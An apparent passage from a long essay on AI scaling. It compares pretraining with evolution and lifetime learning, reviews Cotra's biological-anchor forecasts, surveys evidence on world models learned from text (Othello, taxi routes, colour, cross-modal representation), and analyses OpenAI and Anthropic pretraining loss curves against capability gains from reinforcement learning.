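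Patel raised the genome's small size with Karpathy, giving it as 3 gigabytes. That figure assumes one byte per DNA letter, but each letter needs only 2 bits, which brings the total to 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, nearly 200 times as much. Patel argued that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA must contain learning algorithms in some extremely compressed form. He defended comparing pretraining to evolution on practical grounds, because pretraining gets a system to the point where reinforcement learning works.

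### Three ways to match AI training with nature

Patel also suggested a way to defend the comparison between pretraining and evolution. During pretraining, a model learns how to learn from examples in its prompt, so the prompt could be the model's lifetime. He calculated that Llama 3's weights store about 0.07 bits for each token of training data, whereas the model's working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to what a person has in mind right now. On this reading, models already have both an evolution and a lifetime, but each lifetime lasts only as long as a conversation.

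If pretraining corresponds to childhood instead, a model has been brought up on far more words than any child hears, yet it still learns new things less reliably than a teenager. More pretraining might help, but the teenager's advantage evidently comes from something else. The childhood comparison fits the storage figures better, because a brain's connections, like a model's weights, take their final form through learning. It doesn't fit the training method as well, because, as Karpathy points out, animals may watch a demonstration, but nobody forces their every movement to match it, whereas pretraining forces a model to match each token of its text.

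The genome argument suggests that evolution's real counterpart is the work of AI researchers, who try out network designs, losses and training methods and keep what works. The result is a short recipe that a training run uses to produce a large network. Karpathy's microGPT, which he describes in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, fits everything needed to train and run a small GPT into a single Python file. That file is tiny compared with the network a large training run produces, much as a genome is tiny compared with a brain. Patel came close to this reading when he told Marblestone that evolution may have found the brain's "hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. If Marblestone is right, evolution also found the rewards, which a programmer might write in a thousand lines of code.

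The size argument is weakest against this third comparison, though researchers, unlike natural selection, can reason about why an experiment failed. The comparison leaves the broad scaling thesis uncertain, because researchers may already have found a good enough recipe, in which case scaling it is the right thing to do, or they may still be missing a few lines of it.

### Forecasts based on a lifetime and on evolution

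The choice of comparison greatly affects forecasts. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how many arithmetic operations training such a system would take and when someone could afford them.

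Her lowest estimate is based on one human lifetime. She assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to mature:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Her highest estimate is based on evolution. The first nervous systems appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. For most of that time, the typical animal was something like a tiny worm, and she put the combined activity of all nervous systems at about 10^25 operations a second:

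10^16 × 10^25 = 10^41 operations

The second figure is 100 million billion times the first, and it excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

A standard rule of thumb for comparing training runs with these figures is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For Chinchilla, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23 operations. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because developers seldom publish their own.

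| Training run or anchor | Operations | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 6 × 10^24 | 6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 |

If training is equivalent to childhood, computing power stopped being the obstacle several years ago. But if a training run has to repeat evolution, getting from Grok 4's figure to 10^41 would take about 20 years even with the largest runs growing fivefold every year, and it is hard to see who would pay for the later ones.

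Cotra gave 5% weight to the lifetime anchor and 10% to the evolution anchor, the two extremes. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which combined the size of the brain with scaling laws for neural networks. One of these assumed a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Overall, she forecast roughly even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, criticized the whole method of forecasting AI from biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the number of operations a process needs depends on how it works, and that machines do not work like brains or natural selection, so the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much an engineer will need. Yudkowsky cited Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that matching a brain would take about 10^13 operations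 a second and expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed soon after 2000 but were not intelligent, because nobody knew what program to run on them.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. Engineers can surely do better than blind mutation, so 10^41 should be a generous upper limit. This argument assumes that evolution was reasonably likely to succeed.

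### What if evolution was lucky?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already examined that assumption in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. If only one planet in a trillion ever produced intelligent life, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had succeeded there. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations covers only the run that worked. At odds of one in a trillion, someone repeating evolution would need about a trillion attempts, or 10^53 operations, to expect one success.

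The same effect makes it hard to infer difficulty from time. Suppose life has 5 billion years to take a step that would normally take far longer. On the rare planets where the step happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point, so it takes 2.5 billion years on average, whether it would normally take 100 billion years or 100 trillion. A long delay can show that a step was hard, but not how hard. A quick step is more informative, because very hard steps would rarely happen quickly, even on the planets where they happen in time.

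Patel argued to Karpathy that squirrel-like intelligence appeared right after the Cambrian explosion, and that this suggests the underlying algorithm is simple. But even the first mammals appeared about 300 million years after the first vertebrates, so this took much longer than he implied.

Karpathy's point about ravens is better evidence. Their brains are organized quite differently from ours, which suggests that intelligence evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom also stress such cases, because people could exist whether or not birds became intelligent, so the selection effect does not explain them. These cases make it unlikely that getting from early animals to raven-level intelligence took extraordinary luck. They cannot rule out luck before the bird and human lineages split, or in the last step to language and culture, which only our lineage is known to have taken.

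### How the forecasts have fared

The lifetime anchor was too low if taken literally. GPT-4 used about 20 lifetimes' worth of operations and scored 27% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The evolution anchor looks far too high. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that models now complete software engineering tasks that take professionals a full day, and the training runs behind them cannot have used anywhere near 10^41 operations. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040, and even that now looks late to many forecasters. Yudkowsky's objection has held up well, since neither biological figure was a useful guide by itself, and so has Karnofsky's defence, since progress has come between the bounds.

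In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. By December he found that he no longer had to correct large pieces of work from the latest coding agents. He had based the decade on intuition from about 15 years in the field, not on the comparison with evolution, so the agents' faster progress doesn't refute the comparison. In April 2026 he still called models ghosts, and gave the example of a leading model that can reorganize 100,000 lines of code but may advise someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

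In November 2025, Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He thought the existing approach would go some distance and then "peter out", though it showed little sign of doing so over the following year. He imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first, then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

Hassabis's list of what is missing also consists mostly of things people do throughout their lives. In Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and more consistent performance. He could not imagine the current approach turning out to be a dead end, but he gave even odds that it needs another big idea or two. In an earlier interview, published by CMSWire, he had leaned towards thinking that it did.

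## Whether predicting text produces a model of the world

Continual learning would help a model little if it had no coherent picture of the world to build on. Animals get their sense of objects and places from sight, hearing and touch, and Sutskever and LeCun disagree about whether a network can recover the same structure from words. Researchers can partly check this, because they can inspect every number a network computes and change any of them to see what happens.

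### What would count as a world model

A network turns its input into many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. To test whether the activations contain some fact about the world, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the fact from them.

Success with a probe can mean very little, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed stricter criteria. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data the network receives about it, and f the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model if there is a probe g such that

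g(f(α(w))) ≈ φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the floor plan of a room. Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise the probe might work out the floor plan by itself, and its success would tell us nothing about the network.

An equally simple probe must also be unable to get φ(w) directly from the input or the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that seems to meet the basic definition. They read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough geographic information, presumably because people mention Paris and Lyon together more often than Paris and Osaka. Llama-2 may therefore have needed little computation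 to represent where cities are. That makes the finding weaker evidence about what networks compute, but it supports the claim that text contains a lot of information about the world.

A network may contain a world model that has no effect on its output, because the model could be encoded in activations that the network doesn't use to produce words. Researchers test for this by changing the encoded information and checking whether the output changes to match. OpenAI's researchers did this with the neuron they had found in their Amazon review network. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive ones.

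This definition covers only how things are at a given moment. It doesn't require a network to predict the results of actions, which is what LeCun wants from a world model.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The clearest example of a network that forms a world model and uses it comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows only where players put their discs. Working out which moves are legal also requires knowing the current colour of every disc, and some discs change colour many times.

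Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on such lists, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The network was given no board, no rules and no information about which squares were next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorized games, because a copy trained without any games that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

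The team then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, the team took 1,000 positions and altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for positions that cannot occur in a legal game, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned how to respond to those positions from examples, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

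One weakness of this result was that it required a fairly complex probe. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, switching the labels every turn. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and the researchers could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

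Later work extended the result to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer network, and clearer ones in deeper networks.

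Nanda and colleagues found, however, that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts, since near the end of the game most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

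The training games also made a difference. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. This version had far fewer games to learn from, and experts avoid most legal moves. Either difference could explain why the probe recovered the board less accurately.

### Good directions from an impossible map

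A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, which makes the game an unusually easy case. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used a messier one. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides, and the networks learned to give nearly flawless directions. But when the team worked out what the city would have to look like for all the networks' directions to make sense, the result was full of nonsensical routes and broke the laws of physics, according to the publication Transformer.

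The faulty map led to failures when the researchers forced detours. With detours at about 1% of turns, the share of trips that a network completed correctly fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random routes performed much better than those trained on efficient ones, which fits the difference between random and championship games in Othello.

Vafa and other colleagues went on to study planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

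F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should have found the new task easy. Instead, its forces followed no sensible formula, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one group of simulated solar systems to another.

These results are consistent with the Othello studies. A network learns only the distinctions that help to predict its training data. In random Othello games, a mistake about almost any disc will eventually lead to an illegal move. Drivers who take efficient routes rarely approach a corner from an odd direction, so an imaginary street there causes almost no prediction errors until someone forces a detour. Orbits can be predicted without any knowledge of forces. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses in 1609,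 almost 80 years before Newton published his law of gravity, and astronomers could predict positions well from Kepler's rules alone.

The studies also tested different things. Editing the network's representation of the Othello board showed that the network used it, but not that every prediction depended on it. The taxi study tested whether all of a network's directions fitted a single map, which is much harder to pass. A network can represent part of its world accurately and rely on shortcuts for the rest. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues suspect that the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system is "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

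So prediction can produce a world model, but only one as accurate as predicting the data requires. Pretraining text may require a more accurate model than taxi routes do, because it is far more varied. It describes the same city in maps, novels, police reports and complaints about traffic, and a false street that fits one of these may not fit the others. But people write much less about strange situations than ordinary ones, so the text may not require as much accuracy about them. The networks in these experiments were small and mostly learned from one kind of sequence. Their failures show how prediction can go wrong, but we can't infer from them how often it does in a large language model.

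### What words teach about colour and appearance

Colour is a good test of whether text can supply what the senses usually provide, because nobody can hear or touch it. Sutskever has said that text-only networks place red closer to orange than to blue, and experiments support this. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that the arrangement of colours in the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, resembled a standard three-dimensional colour space.

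Lupyan et al. cite later work by Raja Marjieh and colleagues as evidence that language models learn perceptual relationships. Marjieh's team asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were. The ratings agreed well with people's, and the colour ratings were good enough to reconstruct the colour wheel. GPT-4, the strongest of these models, had learned from images as well as text, so its results can't show what a model can learn from text alone. However, its ratings also agreed with people's for senses such as taste, for which it had no direct data.

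People born blind provide a human comparison for language models. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on size, shape and texture, but not on colour.

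This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can guess that it has fur, even if nobody has told them so.

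A language model could make the same inference, and it may do better on colour because it has read far more descriptions than any person will hear. But blind people have touched fur and feathers, so their success doesn't show that words alone are enough.

These studies also test only relations, such as which colours are alike or which animals share a texture. A model could get all of them right and still not know what red looks like, as Chalmers would expect of a thinker without senses. For most practical purposes, only the relations matter. To find out whether a model can learn them in enough detail, researchers have compared language models with models that learned from images.

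### Whether text and images lead to the same representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. If this is right, it hardly matters whether a model starts with text or images.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair, the researchers used these numbers to find the ten pictures most similar to its picture and the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of those ten pictures whose own captions were among the ten captions. Two models that always picked out the same pairs would score 1, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Stronger language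 models tended to score higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test and got 0.135 for a vision model paired with a language model, so between one and two of the ten neighbours matched on average. They argue that even this overstates the agreement. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car simply because there are few other cars. In a larger collection, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

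When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The team also found that, among the newest language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer came with closer agreement with vision models.

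Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of that last result to poor captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often don't describe the picture. With careful descriptions written by people, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge agreed more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. The highest agreement scores between language and vision models were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This comparison also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so it too mostly measured agreement on broad categories.

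Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026). Their theorem is about JEPA, LeCun's method of predicting summaries, not language models. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that it should represent similarly, such as two captions of one scene. Suppose one JEPA learns from text and another from images, and the pairs connect the same scenes in both. Both then have to solve the same mathematical problem, written in different coordinates. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, both networks must find the same arrangement of scenes, though one may be rotated.

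The proof assumes that each picture or caption identifies a scene completely, but real captions don't. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions of the theorem. They also argue less formally that next-token prediction is a poor way to reach a shared representation, because it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. Both have the same author and style, so a language model uses part of its capacity to model wording unrelated to the scene.

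They tested this with a text JEPA of 109 million parameters, trained on texts about 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, while the far larger language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154. Cadot reported this result, but the difference is small, at about 1.8 matching neighbours out of ten compared with 1.5. Scores also varied between training runs, averaging 0.168 over four.

A more important problem is that an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, so some visual information reached the text JEPA through the captions. The score was 0.107 with the captioner's texts and 0.060 with only the original web texts and paraphrases of them. The comparison with Qwen therefore doesn't show what a JEPA could learn from ordinary text.

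The comparison between training methods is more convincing, because both used the same texts. A network of the same size trained to predict the next token scored only 0.111. This supports LeCun's criticism of next-token prediction, but the comparison also casts some doubt on his claim about text, because a network that never received an image agreed fairly well with a vision model after learning from suitable descriptions by a different method.

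*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the shared arrangement alone can match images to captions, with no information about which belong together. The program grouped each collection into clusters, matched the clusters in the way that best preserved the similarities between them, and then refined the matching. On average, about 15% of the captions ended up closer to an image than its true caption did, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. The method sorted photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, but it rarely identified the exact caption.

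These scores all measure whether representations are similar, not whether models use them in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested for similar use in recent open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, which learned only from text, and Qwen3-VL-2B, which can answer questions about pictures, they calculated which change in each model's activations would most increase its tendency to produce a given word. They then used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best matched one model's changes to the other's.

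The word "elephant" was not among them. The researchers took the change that turns "dog" into "elephant" in the text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the other model's activations for a photograph of a dog. The model's output then described an elephant, but only for the part of the picture where they had made the change.

Qwen3-VL learned from text as well as images, so it might have picked up this arrangement from the text. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. A language model's representation of a word, once rotated, raised the score of the right category above almost all of the other 999, and the method also worked in the opposite direction. Language still had some influence on the classifiers, because people had sorted their training pictures into categories that correspond to nouns.

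This is the best evidence so far that larger models trained on text represent kinds of objects in a way that a visual system could use. More scale may not add much, since the agreement between language models stopped rising at around a billion parameters. The picture tests also covered only which object is present, not, for example, how the result differs when an elephant or a dog sits on a chair. LeCun thinks text fails to provide that kind of knowledge.

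## How much recent progress comes from better prediction

The Othello networks learned only by predicting moves, so whatever they represented about the board came from prediction. The leading language models have also been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so it is harder to tell where their abilities come from. In 2024 and 2025, many people believed that better prediction was no longer contributing much to progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published relevant data.

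### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

Sutskever made the best-known statement of this belief in December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it" would end. He said computing power would keep growing but training data would not, because there is only one internet. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had already estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, they expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

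In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes quoting OpenAI staff, the company had treated each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number would be a tenfold increase. The model was better than its predecessors, but not strikingly so. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it a "nothing burger" and saw it as further evidence that adding data and computing power was producing diminishing returns.

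OpenAI then used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to practical constraints rather than a retreat from scaling. Extending post-training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and the experiments cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model.

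The limited supply of text has not stopped progress so far. If a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the lower limit for GPT-6 Astra, doubled every year, it would pass LeCun's figure for nearly all public text, 20 to 30 trillion, within two years and reach Villalobos's 300 trillion in about five. The two estimates differ so much partly because they depend on which text is considered worth counting.

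Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as an equal amount of new text. Patel and Han's finding that better data was worth 12 times more computing power also suggests that higher-quality data can partly make up for having less of it. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but not necessarily any more human writing.

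### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's private code. A model may have seen almost any public text during training, so a low loss on public text could come from memory. For this reason, the staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* already considered the company's code their best test, and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is one repository holding all of a company's code).

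虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) summarizes the loss levels Pachocki considers important. The table adds the typical probability that a model at each level assigns to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Abilities that transform mathematics and cybersecurity |
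| 0.76 | 47% | A series of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Possibly another sudden change |

These losses are much lower than the Chinchilla formula's floor of 1.69 nats for ordinary text, because code is more predictable. The last row is a forecast, while the others describe existing models. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had worked out in advance which ability would come with which loss. The curve shows that ability has risen as loss has fallen, but it provides no theory for predicting what a loss of 0.70 will bring.

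The loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that tests AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to the loss before the change and another to the loss after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and about eight and a half months at the later one. Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing power should not produce a speed-up like this.

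### How far to trust the curve

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

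Ord also objected to testing models only on code, because newer models train on more of it. Their loss on code could fall quickly even if they were hardly getting better at predicting anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. Models with a low loss on one kind of text generally had a low loss on the others, which is some evidence against Ord's objection. OpenAI's models could still be an exception, but testing only on code does not seem badly misleading.

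Another problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from a list of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. A longer list contains longer tokens, which are harder to predict because each covers more text. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 on it, for a total of 910 nats. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of

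910 / 950 = 0.96

If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some real improvement around 2024, making the early part of the curve too flat and the later speed-up look too large. But the change cannot explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more mundane explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use before. The loss would then have fallen quickly because the company was catching up, and the fast rate might not last.

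Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Those shapes suggest that pretraining had stalled at one company, not that the method had reached its limit. Marcus was right that GPT-4.5 brought only a modest gain, but wrong if he concluded that more pretraining would bring little.

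### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfectly measured loss would leave out much of what has made models more capable. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
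| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, with practically the same loss. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained 16.6 points a year, so 22 points is about 16 months of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved at nearly equal losses, but by less, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

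GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, was much better at prediction than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Better prediction therefore helped, but less than the training that produced o3.

The loss misses much of this progress because it measures prediction one token at a time, whereas o3 can write thousands of tokens before answering. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will get the whole proof right in 0.95^20, or about 36%, of attempts. If it learns to check its work and gets each step right 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 82%. A model can learn this habit without getting better at predicting the next token in someone else's code.

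Reinforcement learning may look more important on this index than it is for intelligence in general. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed a clear speed-up, best described as a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no speed-up, although it covered only about a year of models from before the change. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

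The timing also points to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, compares the capability trends of individual companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in speed about a year later. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later. If each company sped up once, at a different time, reinforcement learning alone would explain both cases. However, the data are sparse, and the two speed-ups could have different causes.

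### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's comparison covers a few well-known models. Ivanov estimated the size of the effect across his 19 open reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss of its base model (the model as it was after pretraining) and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall:

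6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

So about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%. Ivanov also thinks the figure may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's, especially if their developers could no longer improve pretraining and focused entirely on the later stages of training.

The estimate probably understates what post-training has contributed since 2024. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the formula leaves out the initial jump to reasoning, a gain of 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. But "everything except loss" covers more than reinforcement learning. It also includes, for instance, better examples in post-training and changes to the pretraining data that prepare a model for later training without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

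If half of progress comes from better prediction, the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 should have made its models improve noticeably faster. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching change. In a preliminary note, three METR researchers suggest that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how effectively it uses extra tokens to work on a problem. They think the balance between the two has shifted over time among OpenAI's models.

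The index could rise steadily even if the gains from prediction and from reinforcement learning were each uneven. Between 2023 and late 2025, the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed, and Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In 2026, the loss fell rapidly while the index kept rising at about the same rate. The gains from reinforcement learning may therefore have shrunk just as the gains from prediction returned.

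The gains from reinforcement learning may slow down. Developers at first used far less computing power for it than for pretraining, so they could increase it very quickly. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this can happen only once, because after reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining, its computing power can grow only as fast as the total. The commenter thought it had nearly caught up in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If the extra growth ended there, it would have brought later abilities forward by less than a year. This is plausible, but the published data do not separate the contributions of reinforcement learning and pretraining well enough to confirm it.

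### What the loss data mean for the scaling theses

Text prediction hardly improved between GPT-4o and o3, so o3's abilities cannot count as evidence that prediction is enough. This removes a popular argument for the strict scaling thesis, namely that models keep getting smarter as they get better at predicting text.

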